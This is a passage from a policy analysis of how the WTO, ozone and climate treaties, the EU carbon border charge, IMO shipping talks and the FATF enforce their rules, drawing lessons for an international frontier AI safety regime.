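The World Trade Organization (WTO) has often told powerful members to give up something they valued. *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020) counts 623 disputes between members from 1995 to mid-2020. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes in all areas of international law, had dealt with only 178 since 1947.

Trade is the standard example of a regime that benefits its members. Each government lowers its tariffs on other members' goods, and in return its own exporters gain access to those members' markets. This access is a club good because governments can withhold it selectively. If one member breaks its promises, another can raise tariffs on that member's goods alone.

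Few regimes outside trade can enforce their rules by withdrawing reciprocal benefits. Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, pointed out that human rights treaties involve no comparable exchange. A government loses little when another government mistreats its own citizens, and it has no matching benefit to withdraw in response. In disarmament, every state has an interest in every other state's compliance, so treaties rely on independent inspection. Rules on frontier AI safety look more like disarmament rules than trade rules.

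Trade breaches are also fairly easy to detect, because exporters who lose sales complain to their governments. Retaliation gives some firms in the offending country a reason to want their government to comply. American cotton growers may like an illegal subsidy, but American manufacturers have reason to lobby against it if it leads to higher tariffs on their goods abroad.

### How a dispute works

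A dispute starts when one government asks another for consultations. If they can't settle it, the complainant can ask for a panel, a temporary group of experts who establish the facts and decide whether the measure breaks WTO rules. Either side could originally appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing body of seven people who reviewed only the panel's legal reasoning. The WTO gives these target times:

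| Stage | Target |
|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days |
| Setting up the panel | 45 days |
| Panel's report to the two parties | 6 months |
| Report to all members | 3 weeks |
| Members adopt the report, if nobody appeals | 60 days |
| Appeal | 60–90 days |
| Members adopt the appeal report | 30 days |

This adds up to about a year without an appeal and 15 months with one. In practice, disputes take much longer. *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* (Reich, 2017) found that disputes begun between 1995 and 1999 took an average of 23 months from the request for consultations to the adoption of a ruling, and those begun between 2007 and 2011 took 28 months.

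The loser then has a "reasonable period" to change its measure. If the winner thinks the changes are inadequate, it can ask for a second panel to judge them. If the loser still hasn't complied, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators set the amount, and nobody can appeal their decision. The retaliation must stop once the loser complies.

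A government that loses a WTO dispute can't block the ruling alone, because members adopt it unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Before 1995, adoption required everyone's consent, so the loser could veto a ruling. Other governments did this to the United States, which responded by using Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, a law that lets it retaliate on its own against trade practices it considers unfair. The 1995 rules were partly a bargain in which other members accepted binding rulings and strict deadlines, and expected the United States in return to bring its complaints to the WTO instead of acting alone.

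### Balance, not punishment

WTO retaliation is meant to restore the balance of the original bargain. If a breach costs a member $100 million a year in exports, that member may block roughly the same amount of the offender's exports. The injured member gets nothing for the sales it lost while the case was under way.

This limit makes some breaches worthwhile. Suppose an illegal subsidy is worth $400 million a year to the government that pays it and costs each of four trading partners $100 million. If only one partner pursues the case through to retaliation, the offender loses $100 million of exports and has good reason to keep the subsidy. Even if all four did, and the litigation took three years, the offender would have gained $1.2 billion before anyone retaliated. Downs and colleagues rightly argued that to deter a breach, a penalty has to match the offender's gain rather than the victim's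 loss.

A member that accepts retaliation is still formally required to comply, but Hoekman and colleagues observed that in practice members can "buy their way out". This fits the earlier explanation that governments want the consequences of a breach to be tolerable because they expect pressure from domestic industries. Letting members buy their way out is acceptable for cotton or steel, where the harm is mostly financial and stops when the measure does. It would work poorly for a dangerous AI training run, which could be finished long before arbitrators set the amount of retaliation.

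### Brazil and the cotton subsidies

In 2002, Brazil complained that American subsidies encouraged farmers to grow too much cotton, which lowered the world price and hurt Brazilian growers. A panel largely agreed in September 2004. It objected to payments that rose when cotton prices fell, and to other programmes that subsidised exports or rewarded mills for buying American cotton. The Appellate Body upheld the main findings.

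The United States made some changes, but Brazil thought them inadequate. A second panel agreed with Brazil in December 2007, and the Appellate Body upheld that ruling in June 2008. In August 2009, seven years after the case began, the arbitrators decided how far Brazil could retaliate.

Brazil had asked for $3 billion. The arbitrators estimated that the price-linked payments cost all producers outside the United States about that much each year, but they counted only Brazil's share, roughly 5 percent. The US trade representative's office (USTR 2009) reported that, with a similar amount added for export credit guarantees, the total was $294.7 million based on 2006 figures. The credit guarantee portion varied each year with use of the programme. Using 2008 data, Brazil announced a ceiling of $829.3 million for the year from April 2010.

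According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, higher tariffs on American goods would have raised costs for Brazilian manufacturers that used them. Brazil had therefore asked for permission to suspend its obligations on services and intellectual property. The arbitrators allowed this only for retaliation above a certain threshold, so Brazil could use it for $268.3 million of the $829.3 million total. By suspending these obligations, a smaller state can hurt a larger one without paying more for imported machinery.

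Brazil never carried out the threat. In April 2010, the two governments made a deal, and the United States began paying to avoid retaliation.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Retaliation Brazil requested | $3 billion |
| Arbitrators' award on 2006 figures | $294.7 million |
| Ceiling Brazil announced for 2010–11 | $829.3 million |
| Annual American payment from 2010 | $147.3 million |
| Total paid by October 2013, when payments stopped | about $496 million |
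| Final payment under the October 2014 settlement | $300 million |

The payments went to a fund that mainly helped Brazil's cotton industry. They came to about $796 million over the whole dispute, less than the $829.3 million in retaliation that Brazil had announced for a single year. But Brazil would not have received that sum by blocking imports, and blocking them would have imposed costs on its own buyers.

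Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million* criticised the United States for paying "for the privilege of continuing to subsidize its own farmers". This describes the 2010 deal fairly but leaves out some of what changed. Congress ended the payments to exporters and mills in 2006 and two of the credit programmes in 2008. The 2014 farm law replaced most price and income support with subsidised insurance for cotton, but not for any other major crop. The Congressional Research Service thought cotton would probably not have lost this protection without the WTO case. In the settlement, the United States also tightened its remaining credit guarantees, and Brazil agreed not to bring new cases against American cotton support while the 2014 law was in force.

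Brazil could not decide when the farm programmes changed. Only Congress could change them, and it normally did so when it rewrote the whole farm law every few years. The United States also reduced the penalty by ending, in 2010, its guarantees for loans made by Brazilian banks and loans for exports to Brazil, which counted heavily in the arbitrators' formula. This lowered the amount of retaliation Brazil was allowed, although total use of the guarantee programme had grown since 2008.

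Most states could not have done even as well as Brazil. The same subsidies harmed Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali. According to the Carnegie Endowment, these four countries sought direct compensation instead of using the dispute process as Brazil did. From 1995 to 2015, the least developed countries together made only one request for consultations and never asked for a panel. Reich suggests several reasons, including the cost of lawyers, fear of offending a powerful partner, and markets too small for retaliation to matter.

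### How often losers comply

Reich estimated that losing governments complied with about 80 percent of rulings between 1995 and 2015. He had no direct measure of compliance, so he treated a request for permission to retaliate as a sign that the loser had not complied. Panels or the Appellate Body found violations in 141 disputes, and such requests followed in 27. Because several governments can win the same dispute, he also counted winning complainants:

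| Losing government | Winning complainants | Requests to retaliate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 26 | 35% |
| Developing countries | 52 | 1 | 2% |
| Other members (by subtraction) | 65 | 11 | 17% |
| All | 192 | 38 | 20% |

The measure can overstate compliance, because a winner that sees no point in retaliating won't ask for permission, and the loser then counts as compliant. Some losers also comply after a request, which biases the estimate the other way. The American figure partly reflects a single law, which accounted for eight of the 26 requests and passed anti-dumping duties on to the firms that had asked for them. Even so, the pattern is what we would expect if the threat of retaliation matters, because a small economy that loses to a large one has more to fear than the United States does.

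Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2010) tested whether dispute settlement works by threatening the loser or by clarifying complicated rules and helping the parties reach a settlement. They examined how WTO disputes from 1995 to 2006 escalated, using a model in which governments anticipate what will happen at later stages. The results mostly favoured clarification. This supports the managerial school, but retaliation was available throughout those years, so the study doesn't show how well clarification works when retaliation is unavailable.

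### How much membership is worth

The strength of a threat to withdraw market access depends on how valuable the access is, and economists disagree about how much WTO membership adds to trade. In 2004, the economist Andrew Rose found little evidence that members traded more than outsiders. Michael Tomz, Judith Goldstein and Douglas Rivers replied in 2007 that he had counted many territories and newly independent states as outsiders although they already had rights and duties under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor. Once they corrected this, they found that the regime had increased trade substantially.

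Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei also found a large effect in 2007, but mainly for rich countries. Developing countries had often joined without having to cut their tariffs much. This fits the idea of a reciprocal bargain, since the members that opened their markets more also gained more.

The estimates that Campos and colleagues collected are mixed, so the disagreement has continued. Some of it comes from selection bias, since countries often join while they are opening their economies anyway. But members may give outsiders the same low tariffs, which makes membership look less valuable than it is. These averages don't measure what the largest economy would lose by ignoring the rules. That economy can bargain for market access country by country, and most of its partners need its market more than it needs any one of theirs.

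### An appeals body with no members

Appellate Body members served four-year terms, and replacing them required the consent of every WTO member. The United States blocked new appointments as terms expired, and the body stopped working in December 2019.

The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never accepted. At a meeting in October 2026, it identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It has also complained about missed deadlines, although Hoekman and colleagues found that panels overran by more than the Appellate Body did. Kucik found in *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva* that the United States lost 89 percent of the disputes brought against it, close to the average of 92 percent for all members. This counts against the idea that the WTO treated the United States worse than other members, but it does little to show whether the judges exceeded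 their powers.

Without the Appellate Body, a losing government can block a panel's ruling by appealing it. Members can't adopt the ruling until the appeal is over, and nobody is there to hear it, so the winner never gets permission to retaliate. In effect, the loser has regained the veto it had before 1995. The United States blocked rulings this way after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022. Indonesia did the same that month, after losing to the EU over its ban on nickel ore exports.

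In 2020, the EU, China and 20 other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between participants. More countries joined in March 2026, according to BusinessEurope's *14th WTO Ministerial fails to deliver key business priorities* (2026). The arrangement restores enforcement among governments that choose to join, but the United States has not.

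Panels can still help governments that want to settle. In July 2026, a panel reported on China's complaint about Türkiye's measures on electric vehicles. The two countries have since asked the WTO to delay adopting the report until 17 December while they negotiate.

### The security exception

WTO rules let members take action they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests. The United States used this exception to defend its steel and aluminium tariffs, but WTO panels reviewed the claim and rejected it.

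In March 2026, the United States proposed that WTO judges stop reviewing claims made under the security exception. If a member invoked the exception, judges would only "note the invocation", according to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). Governments can reasonably object to trade judges assessing their defence needs. But under this proposal, a member could escape a ruling against almost any measure by calling it a matter of security. An AI regime with a similar exception would have the same weakness, since governments can plausibly connect most frontier AI to national security.

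### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, President Trump imposed double-digit tariffs on imports from almost every country, as ABC News' *Trump administration races to rebuild US tariff wall* (2026) describes. The US Supreme Court did more to restrain him than the WTO did. On 20 February 2026, the court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. *Supreme Court Strikes Down President Trump’s Tariffs* (Kaufman, 2026), published by the Tax Foundation, an American research group, analyses the decision. Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026) reports that refunds offset nearly half of the government's tariff revenue for the 2026 fiscal year.

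The administration then rebuilt the tariffs under other laws. In July, it introduced duties of 10 and 12.5 percent on most imports, according to Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*. In late November, it added tariffs on 16 trading partners, including the EU and China, which it accused of building up excess industrial capacity. *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026) cites a forecast that these would raise the average American tariff from 12 percent to more than 14 percent, about where it was before the court's decision. They are based on Section 301, the law that the 1995 bargain was meant to restrain.

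Brazil again asked for a panel against the United States on 24 November 2026, this time over two duties of 25 and 12.5 percent, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States objected, which can delay a panel but not prevent one. If Brazil wins, however, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. In the cotton case, Brazil was eventually authorised to retaliate up to a set amount, which gave it a threat to bargain with. This time, it may have to retaliate without authorisation, which would break the rules it wants to uphold, or negotiate without that threat.

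### The position in late 2026

Most members want the Appellate Body back. At the November meeting, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that members start filling its vacancies. The United States refused again, saying that the body should not resume while members were still discussing reform.

Those discussions have produced little. Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026 but failed to agree on an overall declaration or a programme for reform, according to Bocconi University's *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*. They also let a 28-year-old ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions lapse. Smaller groups made more progress, with 66 members deciding to start applying an agreement on electronic commerce among themselves.

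Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found no reported progress on reforming dispute settlement since December 2024. In September 2026, members agreed that they first needed to relearn how the system had developed. They hope for some result on wider reform at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028.

The United States also disputes most-favoured-nation treatment, the principle that each member should treat all other members' goods equally. In a letter on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2025), one senator objected that the administration had abandoned this principle without consulting Congress, which had written it into American law. The disagreement is therefore about the terms of the bargain as well as how to enforce them.

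### The lesson for other regimes

The trade regime supports the case for benefits that members can withdraw. For about 25 years, most governments that lost disputes seem to have complied with the rulings, and even the United States changed its cotton programmes when threatened with the loss of trade benefits. But such threats worked only while the United States, the largest member, was willing to let others enforce the rules against it.

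Members could have made obstruction harder by letting judges stay in office until their successors arrived, or by appointing judges by majority vote. An AI regime could avoid giving every member a veto over who judges breaches. But no voting rule can force a powerful state to obey a judgment or stay in the regime.

The other members could still retaliate together. They would have far more leverage as a group than Brazil had alone, but each would bear the cost of its own tariffs and might become a target for American retaliation, so each has a reason to let others go first or to make a separate deal. The threat of losing benefits can enforce a regime's rules until its largest member no longer wants them enforced. After that, the others can enforce them only if they overcome this free-riding problem. In an AI regime, they might also depend on that member for the chips and models they would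 need to withhold.

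## What the ozone and climate treaties show

The ozone layer and the climate are public goods, so the treaties that protect them face the same free-riding problem as an AI safety regime. The ozone treaty addresses it by restricting trade with outsiders and paying poorer members' compliance costs, whereas the Paris Agreement on climate change relies on pledges and public review.

### The Montreal Protocol

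Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited how much of these chemicals each member could produce and consume. It took effect once eleven states that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so countries that consumed little could not bring it into force alone.

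Members also agreed to stop trading the chemicals with outsiders. The treaty's original wording, reproduced in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required each member to ban imports from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing members could not export the chemicals to non-members, and an amendment extended this ban to all members. Members also had three years to list products that contained the chemicals, and would then ban imports of those too. According to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with outsiders, partly to stop free-riding.

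A non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it kept to the limits. The policy researcher Duncan Brack found that negotiators later disagreed about what the ban was for. Some mainly wanted more members, while others wanted to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and saw extra members as a side effect. The second aim helps explain why the threat was believable, since members that carried it out would be protecting their own chemical companies from unregulated competitors.

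The ban seems to have influenced at least some governments. South Korea had been expanding its own CFC production, but it also exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, and it joined the treaty in 1992.

China and India would not join the ozone treaty without financial help. In 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion, or roughly $170 million a year. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person also got ten extra years to meet each limit.

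The Protocol is also unusual in letting a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. That majority must include majorities of both developed and developing members, and the new limits bind every member. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries were due to follow by 2010. Every UN member had joined the treaty by 2009, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it originally set out to eliminate. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

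### Would it have happened anyway?

The main rival explanation for this success is that the ozone problem was easy. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the United States would gain far more than it spent by cutting CFCs, even if no other country did. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compared the agency's figures with an estimate for the 1997 climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol. That estimate drew on Nordhaus's earlier work.

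| | Benefit to the US ($ billion) | Cost to the US ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same CFC cuts by the US alone | 1,363 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |

The ozone benefits came mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the exact figures are unreliable. Even if they were ten times too high, the United States would still have gained by acting alone, so it had no reason to free-ride. By contrast, on Sunstein's figures, the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States 27 times what it gained.

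In 1997, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler examined CFC cuts by 61 countries in the late 1980s. The cuts fitted a model in which each country cut only as much as was in its own interest, and they suggested that the early Protocol may have been more symbolic than cooperative. This is good evidence that self-interest explains the first cuts. It isn't much evidence about the fund or the trade ban, which had most of their effect later.

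Substitutes also made the problem easier, and the treaty helped bring them about. In 1987, companies had no good replacement for CFCs in many uses. DuPont, the largest producer, had said the year before that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Protocol created that market, and the trade ban made it harder for CFC producers outside the treaty to undercut the substitutes. Some electronics manufacturers then found that they could clean circuit boards with soap and water instead of CFCs, which saved them money.

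Self-interest and substitutes probably explain why the rich producers wanted a treaty, but not why China and India joined, since both had low but growing consumption and wanted cheap refrigerators. The fund is the most likely reason they joined, while the trade ban probably mattered more for exporters such as South Korea. Both measures took effect in the early 1990s, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

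### The CFC-11 breach

CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, should have been out of production everywhere by 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The most likely explanation was that someone was releasing about 13,000 more tonnes a year, although governments reported almost no production.

The measurements came from remote stations and could not be used to locate the source. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The source of the rest is not fully known, because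 the stations covered only part of the world.

China inspected factories, closed illegal producers and tightened its controls on the raw materials. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–12 average, and eastern China accounted for roughly 60 percent of the drop. The other members questioned China at their meetings and commissioned studies, but imposed no penalty.

The managerial school can claim this as a success, though it was a fairly easy case. The companies responsible were breaking Chinese law, so the government could comply without giving up anything it wanted. China had also accepted money from the fund to close its CFC factories, which made refusing awkward. The case doesn't show how China would have responded if the government itself had been running the factories.

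Members are still trying to close the gap in monitoring. In July 2026, the Multilateral Fund's executive committee agreed to pilot projects for better atmospheric monitoring, according to the fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

### Kyoto's postponed penalty

The Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised countries emissions targets for 2008 to 2012, on average about 5 percent below 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. A member that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus another 30 percent of it, in the next period.

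A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would therefore lose 130 million from its next allowance. Over five years, this equals interest of about 5.4 percent a year, so the penalty was more like a loan than a fine. The country could also avoid repaying it. Each member had to consent to its next target, so the country could demand one 130 million tonnes looser or refuse to accept any. It could also leave the treaty with a year's notice. The members never adopted the amendment needed to make the penalty legally binding, but this hardly mattered because any state that disliked the penalty could leave.

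The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that spared developing countries from new commitments in the same period or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's administration signed the Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto placed no trade restrictions on non-members, so the United States faced no trade penalty for staying out and still got whatever benefit came from other countries' cuts.

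The American refusal gave Russia a veto. To take effect, the treaty needed members that had produced at least 55 percent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide in 1990, and once the United States refused, it needed Russia to reach that share. In May 2004, the EU agreed to support Russia's entry to the WTO, and Russia ratified the Protocol that November. The outside reward worked, but Russia could meet its target without doing anything because its industry had collapsed in the 1990s.

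The Kyoto Protocol required Canada to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. In December 2011 Canada announced that it would leave the treaty, and its environment minister put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before members' compliance had been assessed, and Canada faced no penalty.

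All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied, according to a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues, although nine did so only by buying credits for emissions cuts made elsewhere. The 36 do not include the United States or Canada, and their compliance was due in large part to the collapse of industry in eastern Europe.

Another Kyoto penalty, suspension from emissions trading, worked better. Members could trade emission allowances only if they kept reliable records. Between 2008 and 2012, the compliance committee suspended Greece, Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine because of faults in their records. All four fixed the faults and regained access. Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine had surplus allowances to sell, so the suspension cost them money immediately. Losing a valuable benefit was enough to make them improve their reporting, though this did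 not require deep emission cuts.

### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own climate target and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. Members report on their progress and review one another's reports. A committee can contact a government that has failed to submit a target or a report, but the treaty requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

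Almost every state joined the Paris Agreement, but their targets have been late and weak. About 95 percent of members missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets, and only around two-thirds of countries had submitted theirs by the time UNEP assessed them in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that fully carrying out the pledges would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 percent from 2025 to 2035. Staying as close as possible to the agreement's 1.5°C goal, with a temporary overshoot, requires a 45 percent cut. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the UN projects 2.6°C of warming this century if countries keep their pledges.

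Still, the Paris Agreement may have done some good. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 but by only 0.8 percent a year after 2016. But cheaper solar and wind power would have slowed this growth without any treaty, and nobody knows how much of the slowdown the agreement caused. On balance, it achieved wide participation and at best modest depth.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. It faced no penalty either time it left. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that the second exit would cancel about 0.1°C of the progress in its warming projections. The other members still had their own pledges to meet, but they had no way to make the world's second-largest emitter keep its pledge.

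### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU has tried on its own to create an outside penalty. Its producers must buy permits for their carbon emissions, which gives companies a reason to move production abroad. Since 1 January 2026, its carbon border adjustment mechanism has put a similar cost on imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

An importer has to buy certificates for the emissions from making its goods. The price follows the EU's carbon market, and EPA Ireland's *CBAM Certificates* lists it at €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second. Importers can buy certificates for their 2026 imports from February 2027 and must hand them in by 30 September. An importer that fails to do so owes €100 per tonne and still has to hand in the certificates, according to CM Trade Law's *Carbon Border Adjustment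 Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). The charge starts small because European producers still get many permits free, and it rises as the EU phases these out by 2034.

The charge can encourage other governments to price carbon because importers may deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose producing a tonne of steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Once the charge applies in full, the importer would owe about €151 at the second-quarter price. If the producer's own government had already charged €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer would owe about €91, and the other €60 would have gone to that government instead of the EU.

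This incentive seems to have had some effect. The Brussels think tank Bruegel studied 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 and found that after the European Commission announced the charge in 2019, countries whose trade was more exposed to it became significantly more likely to adopt carbon pricing. But countries that sell a lot to the EU differ from others in many ways, which might partly explain the finding. Serbia, for example, has recently introduced a carbon price, but it also wants to join the EU, which would require one.

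A separate modelling study from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated that the charge could lead to 73 percent larger emissions cuts than EU climate policy alone, by spreading carbon pricing (Down To Earth, *EU carbon tariff could influence climate policies beyond its borders*). The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and it is too early to check it against actual emissions.

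More countries are pricing carbon. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 pricing policies, seven more than a year earlier, with the most significant developments in India and Vietnam. But the number of policies is a poor measure of how strict they are, because a government could set a very low price or give its exporters a subsidy that cancels it out.

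Nordhaus argued that charges based on carbon content were too weak to bring countries into a climate club. Early evidence suggests that such charges can persuade some countries to take a first step. This is more than his argument might suggest, though still less than he wanted from a club.

Other governments have objected strongly. India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised the EU for acting unilaterally, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Russia has started a formal trade dispute, which EcoPolitic's *CBAM* describes as the first direct challenge. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (November 2026) warned that the conflict could escalate.

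India has also sought relief from the EU's border charge through its trade deal with the EU. Britain plans its own border charge from 2027, and India has persuaded it to recognise India's carbon market, so Indian exporters may get credit in Britain for what they have paid at home. Open Magazine's *India's Carbon Market Wins Recognition* (2026) explains the conditions. In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU promised to work on "additional flexibilities" in how it applied the EU charge.

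Despite these objections, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 to extend the EU's carbon border charge to 417 more products made largely of steel and aluminium from 2028. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), this should raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. A large market can evidently impose such a charge and keep it in place, at least while the charge is still small.

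### The shipping plan

Shipping produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates it, had a plan with much stronger enforcement than the Paris Agreement. Members approved a draft of this plan, the Net-Zero Framework, by 63 votes to 16 in April 2025. Each large ship would have to reduce the emissions from its fuel over time. A ship that missed its target would have to buy "remedial units" at $100 or $380 per tonne, depending on how far it fell short. The money would go to a fund, partly to help developing countries.

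The framework would have been part of MARPOL, the convention that made tankers carry separate ballast tanks. Ports in member states can inspect and detain ships from any country, including non-members, so a state could gain little for its ships by staying out if they needed to visit those ports. In principle, this deals with free-riding better than any of the climate treaties.

Before members could adopt the plan, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported a global fee, as ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports. In October 2025, members voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year. Five switched votes would have defeated the motion, so the threats may well have decided the outcome, although some oil producers would have opposed the plan without them.

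Talks in September 2026 left the framework largely intact, but members again failed to adopt it in December. Most countries still supported its core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the framework harder to implement later (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

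Members instead agreed on an outline for a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that this text replaces the two levels of targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified date. It also leaves the size of the cuts open. Shipping companies that missed their targets could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on the investment, which would make the penalty a poor deterrent.

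Members will negotiate the new text in April 2027. Under the current outline, the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030. The United States has proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead, with liquefied natural gas among the eligible fuels (MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026)). Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, has said it may take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

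### Which features suit AI

The Montreal trade ban is a reasonable model for rules on advanced chips. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a few make most of the most advanced AI chips today, and customs officers could inspect the shipments. The ban is a poor model for rules on products made with AI. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A buyer would have similar trouble telling whether someone had used a forbidden model to write software.

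The ozone fund could pay developing countries because they could show what a new production line cost. An AI fund could pay for regulators and evaluators in states that lack them, and a grace period would do little harm in a state with no frontier developer. Neither measure would work well for states with frontier developers, because states could not agree on a price for a lost military or economic lead, and a ten-year grace period for a leading developer would defeat the purpose of the regime.

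Two of Montreal's procedures would be worth copying. An AI treaty could take effect once states with a set share of the world's frontier compute had joined, instead of a set number of states. A qualified majority could also update the treaty's technical limits without new ratification, which would help keep its rules up to date. But the US government already rejects international control of AI, and it would probably object even more to a rule that let other states outvote it.

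If developers can make AI models much safer while keeping most of the models' value, much as industry could replace CFCs with cheap substitutes, governments will want many of the safeguards for their own sake, and modest rewards and penalties may be enough to get them to adopt the rest. If safety means giving up the most capable systems altogether, the leading states will be closer to the position of the United States under Kyoto.

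Kyoto's main penalty would be even weaker for AI than it was for emissions. A country can in principle make up for excess emissions by emitting less later, but a developer can't undo the risk from a dangerous model by training a smaller one later. The suspension of trading rights is more promising, because it took effect at once and ended when the member fixed the problem. If a member failed to report, an AI regime could likewise suspend its access to shared chips or models until it did.

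The shipping talks also showed a danger missing from the ten-state example, in which members use trade to punish states that stay out. The United States made similar trade threats against states for supporting the proposed regime, before the regime existed to protect them. A country that relies on American chips and cloud services would have even more to fear if Washington treated support for an AI treaty the same way.

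## What financial and tax rules show

The trade, ozone and climate regimes are based on treaties that governments ratified, but much of international finance follows standards that have no legal force. Even so, most countries have changed their laws to match the standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) against money laundering and by the Basel Committee for banks. The global minimum tax instead lets other states collect tax that a company's home state leaves uncollected.

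### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to make it harder for drug traffickers to use banks. Its members later extended its work to terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) reported that it had 39 voluntary members and a staff of 65. The FATF makes 40 recommendations to governments, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to find out who really owns an account. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to more than 200 economies.

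About once a decade, a team of experts evaluates each country. They review its laws, then visit to see whether officials and banks apply them. The round that began in late 2025 puts more weight on whether the laws work in practice, according to Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*

Countries that do badly may be put on one of two public lists. The FATF's *grey list* (2026) names places that have promised to fix serious weaknesses within an agreed time. The blacklist names places that the FATF wants other countries to take precautions in dealing with. These are currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for stricter checks on business with Myanmar.

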